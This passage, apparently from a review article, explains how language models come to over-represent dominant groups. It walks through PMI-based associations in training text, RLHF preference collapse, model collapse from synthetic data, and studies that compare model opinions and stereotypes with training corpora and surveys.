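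The other remedy is to have the model answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for that answer, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that sometimes gives it. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 90%. This would replace many false statements about small groups with "I don't know". Those groups would still get fewer useful answers than the majority, but they would know when to look elsewhere.

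### The unmarked majority

A small group is at a disadvantage when writers mention it too little, but a group can also suffer because of when they mention it. Writers leave out what they expect readers to assume, so an American medical report might mention that a patient is Black and say nothing about race when the patient is White. White patients are then the unmarked majority, meaning that they are most of the people in the text even though the word "White" is rare.

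To separate association from frequency, researchers use pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) ]

where p(x) and p(y) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both. A PMI of 0 means that the two words occur together as often as chance would give. Each additional point doubles the rate. The measure is closely related to what a language model learns, since the probability of y given x is p(y) × 2^PMI.

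Consider an invented corpus of a million patient descriptions, in which 750,000 patients are White, 120,000 are Black and 130,000 belong to other groups. A certain disease affects exactly 1% of each group, so 10,000 descriptions mention it. But the writers believe that it is typical of Black patients, and they mention race accordingly:

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 750,000 | 120,000 |
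| Patients with the disease | 7,500 | 1,200 |
| Descriptions that state the race | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Descriptions that state the race and the disease | 20 | 500 |
| PMI between the race and the disease | 0 | 3.3 |

The word "Black" and the disease appear together in 500 descriptions, ten times the 50 expected by chance, although Black patients are no more likely to have the disease than anyone else.

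A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would give different results depending on the prompt. Asked to describe a patient with the disease, it would mention a Black patient in only 5% of its answers, although 12% of patients with the disease are Black, and most answers would leave race out. If the prompt described a Black patient and asked for the diagnosis, the model would give the disease a probability of 10%, ten times too high. If it had to fill in "Black" or "White" on a form for a patient with the disease, it would choose "Black" about 96% of the time (500 out of 520), because White patients' race was hardly ever written down.

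The same corpus therefore predicts both too few Black patients and too many. Researchers who counted only one of the three outcomes could conclude either that the model underrepresents Black people or that it overrepresents them. Some diseases are more common in some groups, and for those a positive PMI partly reflects a real difference. The skew is the difference between the association in the text and the true one.

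There is some evidence that models absorb associations of this kind. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences for stereotyped sentences correlated with pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how strongly words are associated, in their training text, even after controlling for word frequency.

Adding more text about the minority does little to correct the association. In the invented corpus, duplicating every description that contains the word "Black" would double the group's mentions, but the word and the disease would still occur together 9.6 times as often as chance. Stating everyone's race would work much better. "Black" would then appear in 120,000 descriptions, 1,200 of them with the disease, and the two would occur together only as often as chance (a PMI of 0). Nobody can do this for the whole web, but a developer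 could do it for a specialist medical collection with good records, or have the model look up the true rate of a disease before answering.

Cruder changes to the mix of sources have had uneven effects. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without Reddit. The version without it was closer to neutral on gender, but its race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests.

### Pooling the ratings

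The fourth mechanism works through post-training, and it would operate even if the pretraining text were perfectly balanced. Suppose that a chatbot can answer a contested question in two ways, A and B, and that 80% of the raters prefer A. The developer pools all the ratings and fits one reward score, r, for each answer. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

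This equals 0.8 when e raised to the difference in rewards is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so the fitted difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Training then adjusts the chatbot to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. If β is the weight on the penalty, the best possible policy satisfies

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(gap ÷ β)

If the starting odds are even and the penalty weight is 0.5, the new odds are 4² = 16 to 1. The chatbot then gives answer A about 94% of the time, though a fifth of the raters preferred B. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority more. At a weight of 0.1, the odds are about a million to one. With no penalty, even a 51% majority would get its answer every time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) observe this in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and call the extreme case "preference collapse".

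The starting odds matter just as much. If the weight is 1 and the model starts with even odds, the result matches the raters exactly. If pretraining favoured A by 4 to 1, a weight of 0.5 raises the odds to 64 to 1, so the model gives A 98% of the time. If pretraining favoured B by 4 to 1, the same training gives A 80% of the time, which matches the raters only by coincidence. Xiao and colleagues found that the starting probabilities for pairs of answers in the two models they trained were often close to 0 or 1, possibly because the answers differed in length. Even odds may therefore be unusual in practice.

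The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the reward model fits the ratings perfectly, that training reaches the optimum, and that the prompt gives no hint about who is asking. If the prompt does give a hint, and the ratings show that users in one group prefer B, the reward can differ between groups and the model can still give the minority the answer it prefers. The 80% is a share of the raters, who may be quite different from the users.

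With more than two answers, the majority's favourite doesn't always win. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of its rivals. Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, C, B and the other 45% rank them C, B, A. A gets 55% against each rival. C gets only 45% against A but 100% against B, an average of 72.5%, so C, the compromise, gets the highest reward even though most raters prefer A. This can protect a minority from an answer it strongly dislikes, but critics of the Borda rule say the rule favours bland answers. The result also depends on how developers collect the ratings. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the fitted reward follows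 pairwise majorities if a single person rates each pair.

Two common features of real training can bring the majority's answer back. One is that the model itself generates the answers to be rated, and it may produce many paraphrases of whatever its training text made likely. If it produces ten near-identical versions of A and one each of B and C, the average for C falls to 50%, just below the 51% for A. A majority in the corpus could therefore tilt the reward without changing anyone's opinion. Halpern and colleagues describe a version of the method that gives near-duplicates less weight, though someone still has to define which answers count as duplicates.

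Many developers also replace the ratings of each pair of answers with the majority's verdict before training the reward model, on the theory that disagreement is noise. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the model is trained as if all of them did. This makes sense for a factual question, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. But when raters judge whether an account of a colonial war is fair, it discards a real disagreement, quite possibly one between groups.

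To match the raters, Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. In the two-answer example, the optimum is then 80% and 20%, whatever odds the model started with. Their first version made one small model write barely readable text, so they applied the bonus only to answers that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch with the fitted preferences by 29% and 41% on two models. Nash learning, an alternative, drops the single reward and searches for the policy that does best against every rival policy. It handles circular preferences better but does not help a simple minority, because in the basic version without a penalty, the model always answers A if A beats every other answer head to head.

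None of these methods measures how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. If 80% of raters slightly prefer A, the data are the same as if they strongly preferred it, even if A is deeply insulting to the other 20%. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain conditions, provide enough information to account for the strength of preferences.

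### Training on model-written text

If models exaggerate the majority and later models are trained on their output, the exaggeration could compound. The tax-year example shows how quickly this might happen. A model trained on the 70/20/10 text and sampled at a temperature of 0.5 produces a corpus that is 91% American. A second model, trained only on that corpus and sampled the same way, produces one that is over 99% American, with the United Kingdom at 0.7% and all other countries together at 0.04%.

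Rare content can also disappear without any exaggeration. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this degeneration, called model collapse, in a chain of models where each learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's output. If an expression occurs in a fraction q of documents and the sample has M documents, the chance that the sample misses it is (1 − q)^M. For an expression found in one document in 10,000 and a sample of 10,000, that is about 37%. Once the expression is gone, no later model in the chain can learn it. The process doesn't favour the majority on average, because a few rare expressions become more common by luck, but most rare expressions vanish and common ones hardly ever do.

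Most of the alarming results depend on the assumption that synthetic text completely replaces human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The error on test stories kept rising when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, especially at a low temperature, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that the error of a simpler linear model grows without limit under replacement, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it stays below a fixed ceiling under accumulation. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found only minor degradation when they kept 10% of the original data in each round.

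The data can be skewed even when the error has a ceiling. In the tax-year example, if half of each new corpus is the original human text and half comes from the latest model at a temperature of 0.5, the mix settles at about 84% American, 11% British and 5% other. The British and other shares are roughly half what they were in the original text.

Average error can also hide the loss of rare content. In an experiment with images of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, while details such as glasses seemed to disappear. Their language experiment could hardly have detected a similar loss affecting a minority, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories and the test measured only overall error. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of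 model collapse. They consider a catastrophic decline unlikely, because developers don't delete the old web after training each model. They expect some rare content to be lost, which often harms particular subgroups, but say nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that small communities would probably suffer first because a larger share of their text would be synthetic. Writing with a chatbot is cheap, so the amount of synthetic text in a language may come to depend on how many people speak it, while the amount of human text depends on the speakers' wealth and internet access. A poor country's language would then have a higher share of synthetic text. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues acknowledge that larger languages might be affected first if the share were the same everywhere. Their test, with GPT-2, is preliminary. The most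 affected languages were Swedish and Polish, which are not especially scarce online, and GPT-2 is an old model trained mainly on English.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping human text in every round, sampling at a temperature near 1 and checking rare content separately from the average. Filtering out synthetic text is harder because detectors make mistakes, and Jarvis and colleagues warn that detectors may discard authentic writing in unusual varieties of a language. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the leading laboratories hold large collections of human text from before chatbots became common. Those collections do little to protect languages in which people had written hardly anything online by then.

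## Studies that trace model output back to the training text

To find out whether a model picks up a majority group's dominance from its training text, researchers count something in that text and compare it with the same measure in the model's output. Several teams have done this for diseases, court cases, occupations and stereotypes, mostly with small open models.

A model's output can match its training text because of a group's share of the text or because of the group's associations with other words. The share can affect how often the group appears in the model's answers, but it is a single number for the whole corpus, so it can't explain why the model links the group to diabetes and not to asthma. Word associations can explain that link because they vary by topic.

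### Diseases and the largest group

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear within 250 tokens of words for six racial and ethnic groups in the Pile. White was the most-mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases, usually followed by Black and Hispanic. Indigenous people and Pacific Islanders came last.

They then tested Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on the Pile. For each disease, they put every group in turn into ten sentence templates, such as "Asthma patients are usually Black in America", and ranked the groups by the model's scores for the sentences. White people had the largest share in the corpus for 87 of the 89 diseases, but the models often ranked Black people first, and the top group in the model was generally a poor match for the top group in the corpus. Second from the bottom, the models placed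 Hispanic people for almost every disease, while the corpus had Indigenous people there for 86. Pacific Islanders came last in both rankings.

The corpus counts are seriously flawed because the software counted the word "white" wherever it appeared, including in "white blood cells", a common phrase in medical writing. Some of the mismatch at the top could be a counting error. The low rank of Hispanic people is harder to explain this way, because "Hispanic" has no such second meaning. Chen and colleagues tried a program that takes context into account, but it was too slow for an 825-gigabyte corpus.

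Chen and colleagues also compared the models' rankings with official American figures, which were available for 15 of the diseases. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of groups, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. Tau was close to 0 for Pythia and Mamba. For a wider set of models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, it was at most 0.35 across four languages, with a median of −0.05.

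The near-zero correlation with the official figures is weak evidence that the models lacked medical knowledge, because those figures were rates per 10,000 people in each group, while at least some of the test sentences were about which group most patients belong to. Indigenous people often had the highest rate, but they are no more than about 3% of Americans, so even a disease that is twice as common among them has far more White patients. A model that correctly gave its highest score to "patients are usually White" would have done badly on this comparison. The poor match with the corpus is more informative about where the models' answers come from.

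The language of the test sentence also changed the result. Llama and Mistral models tended to favour Black in English and Spanish, and White in Chinese and French. A group's share of the whole corpus can't explain both results, although its share might differ between the French and English portions. None of the post-training methods applied to Llama 2 70B brought it closer to the official figures, though they made it favour Black less often in English.

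An audit of images shows more clearly that the group that appears most often in a dataset can differ from the group most associated with a topic. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of people in about 400 million captioned web images. About 28% of the people detected were labeled white, roughly four times as many as were labeled Black, the next largest group. More than half could not be classified by race. In images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, people labeled Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the rest of the collection, people labeled Black were about one and a half times as common, and people labeled white were 22% less common.

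These figures imply that White people still outnumbered Black people by about two to one in the crime-related images. A raw count would rank White above Black for crime, while a measure of association would do the reverse. Cross-Care relied on raw counts, which depend on both how often a group is mentioned and what it is associated with. Chen and colleagues have released the counts, so other researchers could divide each one by the group's total mentions and check whether the result better predicts the models' rankings.

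### Court cases and political opinions

Views, like groups, can make up different shares of the training text. If 70% of the documents about a court ruling support it, a model trained on them might support it too. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, guns and voting. Each of eight models chose between two positions on each case 30 times, with varied wording. The researchers then searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from each case and had Llama 3 70B score each document's support for the ruling from 1 to 5.

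Two versions of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, tended to support the same rulings as the documents in their pretraining corpus, Dolma, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.63. Most of the models had no significant correlation with Americans' survey answers about the same cases. The exceptions were Llama 3 70B, which matched Democrats about as well (0.48) as it matched the corpus closest to its own (0.53), and T0, an older model, which matched the public as a whole.

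Squaring the OLMo correlations gives the share of the variation in OLMo's answers that is associated with Dolma's leaning. This is 32% for one version and 40% for the other, so most of the variation is unexplained. The correlations are also imprecise because there are only 32 cases. A standard calculation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.28 to 0.77 and 0.36 to 0.80. In the survey comparisons, too, a correlation below about 0.35 would not be statistically significant with so few cases. But Xu and colleagues also tested the difference directly and found that both OLMo models and GPT-4o matched Dolma significantly better than they matched any of the groups surveyed.

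The keyword search is a rough way to find relevant text. It produced between 57 and about 2,000 usable documents per case and left out anything longer than about 4,000 words. One document it retrieved for *McDonald v. Chicago*, a case about a handgun ban, is an article on Barack Obama's record on guns. Xu and colleagues showed that leaving out a random fifth of the documents hardly changed the averages, but we can't tell from this what different keywords would have found.

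The scoring may be a bigger problem. Llama 3 70B, which scored the documents, was also one of the eight models tested. If it tends to score neutral documents as supporting the positions that language models usually express, every corpus will appear to lean toward those positions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's on a sample of at most 80 documents, which is decent but does not rule out this bias.

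Some of the other results are consistent with that. Six of the eight models correlated significantly with Dolma and with two other web corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR. These six include GPT-4o and Gemma, whose developers haven't disclosed their training data. A less troubling explanation is that the three corpora contain similar opinions, so any of them can stand in for a model's real training text. Either way, the study can't show that the opinions in OLMo's output come from Dolma in particular.

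Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three models with little or no training text in common. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the models' stances correlated with those in the training text at 0.88. This is much higher than in the court study, but with only eight data points, the 95% interval is about 0.46 to 0.98.

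The separate corpora turned out to have very similar stances. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them, by 1.7 to 2.6 times in the pretraining text and by more than 6 times in OLMo 3's example answers. A convincing test would need two corpora that lean in opposite directions. Still, most of the models already showed the correlation before post-training, so the pretraining text is a likelier source of these stances than the example answers or the ratings.

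Both studies measured the balance of opinion on each subject, which, like an association, varies from subject to subject. The model's view tended to match the more common view in the text, but that doesn't show that the group that wrote the most text determines the model's views. If Democrats had written 60% of everything in Dolma, that share would be the same for all 32 cases and couldn't explain why OLMo supported some rulings and opposed others.

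### Women in the text and women at work

Studies of gender can measure how often women appear at all separately from which jobs they appear in. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, retrieved documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted the sentences that mention the occupation together with words such as "she" or "him". Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 of the occupations, and women's share of the mentions was generally lower than their share of American workers in each job. The researchers then had three versions of OLMo 7B write more than three million short texts about people in the same 220 occupations.

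The pretrained version put women in the same jobs as Dolma did and mentioned them only slightly less often overall. The versions with post-training mentioned women more often but still linked them mainly to stereotypically female jobs. Post-training therefore seems to have corrected much of the imbalance in how often women were mentioned, but not the stereotyping. Part of the change could be due to the prompts, however, because the pretrained model had to complete unfinished sentences while the others answered questions.

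Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 made little difference to the pretrained model's results. Under the theory that low temperatures exaggerate the majority, it should turn a 70/30 split into about 77/23. The difference may have been small because a character's gender in a whole passage can depend on many tokens, including the story's earlier details, and the effects of temperature on each token need not add up.

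Girrbach and colleagues found a similar link in models trained on images. They took 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and calculated the proportion of women in the images captioned with each word. They compared this with the gender that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, associated with the word. In a linear fit, the proportion of women explained 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on the test images. For Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, the figure was about 64%.

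The finding on gender probably carries over to language models, since Thaler and colleagues found much the same thing in text. The method is harder to apply to race in text. A photograph usually shows a White person's race even if the caption doesn't mention it, but a count based on text misses people whose race isn't stated. Even with photographs, Girrbach and colleagues couldn't reach a conclusion about how racial bias passes into models, because too few of the categories appeared with people who weren't White. The race labels are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more often than they agreed with the classifier.

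A group's share of the training text has a more straightforward effect on what a model knows. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) traces models' descriptions of 110 cultures back to the training text and reports that the models had memorized more symbols of cultures that the text mentions often than of other cultures. The models also tended to produce common symbols that belong to no particular culture, even when they had memorized more specific ones. A small culture can therefore be at a disadvantage both because a model learns less about it and because the model doesn't use everything it has learned.

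### Changing the training data

A correlation between training text and output could have some other cause, so the best evidence comes from training models on different data and comparing them. Yahia and colleagues did this to study stereotypes, which they also tracked across more than 780 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Their tests use pairs of sentences, such as one saying Italy is full of lazy people and another saying it is full of diligent people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

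In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning to predict ordinary language. Untrained models showed no correlation between this preference and word associations in the corpus, but the correlation became significant by step 2,000 and remained so. This is good evidence that models pick up stereotypes as they learn which words go together.

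The test can hardly detect an effect of a group's share of the training text, so the result is weaker evidence against such an effect than it appears. Both sentences in the example are about Italy, so the amount of text about Italy affects them equally. A model could mention Italians far too rarely in its stories and still get a perfect score.

A score of 50% should mean no preference, but an untrained OLMo 2 model scored 21% on the religion pairs in CrowS-Pairs, one of the two tests. Its internal numbers were still random, so the score presumably reflects the length or wording of the sentences. Across 25 trained models, the average religion score was 44% in CrowS-Pairs, which would mean that the models leaned against the stereotypes, but 64% in StereoSet, the other test. Comparing models with one another is safer than reading much into a single score.

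Those 25 models were trained on different data recipes, which varied the sources and filters but kept the model size and amount of training the same. The effects were irregular. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality score raised the CrowS-Pairs result by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. A mixture of two corpora scored higher on StereoSet than either corpus alone.

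Some of this may be chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which change the starting numbers and the order of the text. The table gives the standard deviation of the CrowS-Pairs scores, a measure of how much they vary, in percentage points:

| Type of stereotype | Ten seeds, same data | 25 data recipes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 1.2 | 1.8 |
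| Race | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Gender | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Religion | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Physical appearance | 5.9 | 3.9 |

The comparison is rough because the ten models were smaller and were trained on a different corpus. But each recipe had only one seed, and if seeds matter as much for the larger models, chance accounts for nearly half of the variance in the overall scores and almost all of the variance in the race scores. A change of 2 or 3 points after adding or removing a source could easily be noise.

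A model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus, had a CrowS-Pairs score of 59.2%. Selecting the top 10% of the corpus with a classifier that favours educational writing lowered the score to 55.4%, and selecting the top 3% lowered it to 52.0%. This effect looks too large to be noise, so changing the data can reduce these stereotypes. However, the filtering may harm minorities, because quality filters often discard more text in minority dialects. None of the 25 recipes was designed to change a particular group's share of the text.

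Indonesian experiments came closer to tracing model output back to the training text. For *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) trained six small models from scratch and tested them on 544 pairs of sentences about local stereotypes. The model trained on Indonesian web pages preferred the stereotype 58.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Wikipedia and 54.6% for news. This order is plausible because editors check encyclopedias and newspapers. But the gap between the highest and lowest scores is only about 21 pairs, and each model had a single run.

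The researchers also replaced a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text with Wikipedia articles in Javanese and Sundanese, two regional languages. This raised the stereotype score in every language tested. Web text gave mostly similar results, although the mix with the most regional text had a lower score in Indonesian. On the face of it, giving smaller languages a larger share made the models more prejudiced.

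A model's stereotype score in Javanese may also rise because the model has learned the language better. A model that barely understands Javanese will guess, which gives a score near 50%. As it learns, it can start to prefer the stereotypes in its Javanese text, and its score will rise even if that text is no more stereotyped than the Indonesian text. Hanif and colleagues suggest something similar for larger models adapted to South-East Asian languages. One of these, Sailor2, preferred stereotypes about 6 points more often on average than the Qwen model it was built from.

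Post-training changed these preferences only slightly in the three model families that Yahia and colleagues examined. The preference for stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2, while the preference for racial stereotypes weakened a little in all three. The researchers also disrupted the models' processing of the group's name, then repaired it with internal signals copied from another version of the same model. Signals from before post-training restored the preference in the finished model about as well as the finished model's own signals did, which suggests that the underlying representation survived post-training.

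This seems to conflict with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can change a model's stance on immigration within the first tenth of training. But Bhatia and colleagues examined the replies that models wrote, while Yahia and colleagues measured the probability of ready-made sentences. A chatbot can learn to avoid writing a stereotype but still assign it a high probability, so audits of finished products can't rely on sentence probabilities alone.

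### Share or association

What the training text associates with a group is a better-supported explanation of how models characterize that group than the group's share of the text. These associations predict which sentences about the group a model prefers and which occupations it links to women. The main evidence for an effect of share concerns how often a group appears when the prompt leaves the choice open, and how much the model knows about the group. OLMo's texts include few women overall, which is consistent with the first effect, and the symbols that models memorize for different cultures are consistent with the second.

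None of these studies varied a group's share of the text separately from its associations, but an experiment could do so with four versions of one corpus. Researchers could raise a group's share without changing its associations by repeating every passage that names the group, whatever the subject, and removing the same amount of other text at random. They could change an association without changing the share by swapping names between passages, taking the group's name out of some passages about a disease and putting it into an equal number of passages about other subjects.

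Suppose that 1,000 of a million passages name the group and that 100 of those mention the disease, which appears in 1% of passages overall. The four versions would look like this:

| Version | Passages naming the group | Those that also mention the disease | Rate of the disease in those passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Share doubled | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Association removed | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
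| Both changes | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |

If models match the frequencies in their training text, doubling the group's share of that text should make the group appear about twice as often when a prompt asks for a description of any patient, but should not change the diagnosis when the prompt names the group. Removing the association between the group and the diagnosis should change the diagnosis but not how often the group appears. If doubling the share also changed the diagnosis, or removing the association did not change it, association would be a worse explanation than it now appears.

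Each version would need several seeds. If the results varied between seeds by 1.2 points, as the overall CrowS-Pairs scores did, ten runs per version would give a standard error of about 0.5 points for the difference between two versions. That makes 40 training runs in total, which is feasible for small models since 25 recipes already exist. The researchers could then fine-tune all 40 models on the same example answers and check whether the differences persist in the models' replies.

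## Whose views and stories language models reproduce

A language model's answers can be skewed in four ways. Each kind of skew needs its own measure, and a model can show one without the others. For example, a chatbot asked about couples who live together before marriage might give some groups' opinions more often than others'. It might answer as if the couple lives in the United States. If the user mentions being Russian, it might attribute to them a strict view of marriage that most Russians don't hold. If the user pastes in the story of their own marriage and asks for a summary, it might leave out the part that mattered most to them.

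### Comparing a model's opinions with a group's

The standard measure comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023). They built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, had asked the public. They put these questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of Americans as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats and people aged 65 or over.

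The comparison has to respect the order of the options. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". The researchers therefore used the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves. The score for a question is

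alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (N − 1)

where N is the number of options, and the final score is the average over all the questions. A perfect match scores 1. In the example, "a fair amount" scores 0.67 and "not at all" scores 0.

The table gives the scores of two OpenAI models. The first had only pretraining, and the second also had post-training on human ratings.

| Americans who call themselves | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
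|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The model text-davinci-003 is further than davinci from every group, including liberals. The change from davinci to text-davinci-003 looks like a move to the left because the closest group to davinci is moderates, while the closest to text-davinci-003 is liberals.

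The likely reason is that it put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Suppose that 70% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a policy. A model that supports it half the time scores 0.8 with liberals and 0.9 with conservatives. A model that always supports it scores 0.7 and 0.4, so it is closer to liberals than to conservatives but a worse match for both. (The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, so post-training may not explain the whole drop.)

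Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. They tested one Anthropic model. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, and asking in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't change this much. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options:

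distance = √( H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q) )

Here P and Q are the two distributions, M is their average, and H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p measures how spread out P is.

A model's answers can be closer to Americans' answers than to any other nationality's and still differ widely from them. One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. If we treat these as the only two answers, the similarity between the model's answers and people's is about 0.55 for the United States, 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia.

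Those models are long out of date, but newer ones also match some groups' judgments better than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 3. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite emails were and how intimate tweets were, each on a five-point scale. Their ratings were then compared with those of 971 people, using the same score as OpinionQA. All of the pretrained models and most of the post-trained ones matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and the models matched college-educated raters best. The average gap in score between White and Black raters was 0.089 for pretrained models and 0.047 for post-trained ones. The smaller gap is like moving about a fifth of the probability from one rating to the next. The gap between men and women was under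 0.01.

Each text had only about six ratings, so a single person may often have represented a whole racial group, which distorts the score. Suppose that 70% of a group would call a comment harmless and 30% would call it extremely offensive. When models are compared with one randomly chosen member at a time, a model that reproduces the 70/30 split scores 0.58 on average, while a model that ignores the disagreement and always answers "harmless" scores 0.70. Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters per group. The groups stayed in the same order for the post-trained models and most pretrained ones, although some gaps shrank.

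Results can also depend on how researchers measure a model's opinions. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports that they either read the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options or ask it to state percentages in words, and that later studies have found that survey answers are unstable and highly sensitive to wording. Small differences between groups on any one test are therefore weak evidence.

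### Views that match no majority

Language models' political answers often differ from the public's, which suggests that models don't simply absorb the majority's opinions. On OpinionQA, davinci's answers were further from those of the American public as a whole than any demographic group's were, according to *AI political opinions differ from most Americans*. Davinci scored 0.791 for similarity to the public, compared with 0.949 for the average group and 0.865 for the least typical group.

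This is a good objection to the claim that models repeat what most people think, but a weaker one to the claim that the training text skews their answers, because a small minority of people can write most of the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in the open corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, but that is weak evidence of how many people lean left. The majority view among the raters can also differ from the public's.

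A model trained on ratings from a perfectly representative group might still not reflect public opinion, because post-training can exaggerate the majority's preference. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes this as a common result of alignment methods, which push models towards a single response where people's opinions vary widely.

The groups that models matched worst also include some not usually counted as minority communities. Santurkar and colleagues found that all nine models poorly represented Mormons, widowed people and people aged 65 or over. Very conservative Americans matched text-davinci-003 least of the five ideological groups, yet the model gave conservative answers on some topics, such as religion. Occhipinti and colleagues' models matched college-educated raters best, although most American adults don't have a bachelor's degree. Population size can't explain both this result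 and the one for White Americans, who are a majority.

For political opinions, "dominant group" is therefore a better term than "majority", because a model that serves a minority badly may not serve the majority well either. "Dominant group" may still need a separate definition for each subject.

### The country or person a model assumes

Opinion surveys ask for a view directly, but many skewed narratives come from details that the user never specified. The test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, in which half of the answers to non-English questions included the American one, measures this with a simple difference:

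US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence

The average was 0.24 across 32 models, ranging from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4. However, an American answer can appear in a response for several reasons, and some are much worse than others:

| How the American answer appears | Share of responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added to a correct local answer | 17.5% | A question in Korean about the phone code gets Korea's code and the American one |
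| Preferred to another valid answer | 8.7% | A question in Spanish about the emergency number gets 911, which is right in Mexico but not in Spain |
| Replaces the local answer | 6.5% | A question in French about "the constitution" gets the date of the American one |
| Used as an explicit comparison | 1.4% | A question in Spanish about verbs gets a comparison with English |

The remaining 16 points or so are probably cases where the local answer happens to match the American one, such as Indonesia's drinking age of 21. The American answer therefore appeared half the time but replaced the local one in only about one response in fifteen. The wrong emergency number could be dangerous, while an unnecessary American phone code is a minor irritation.

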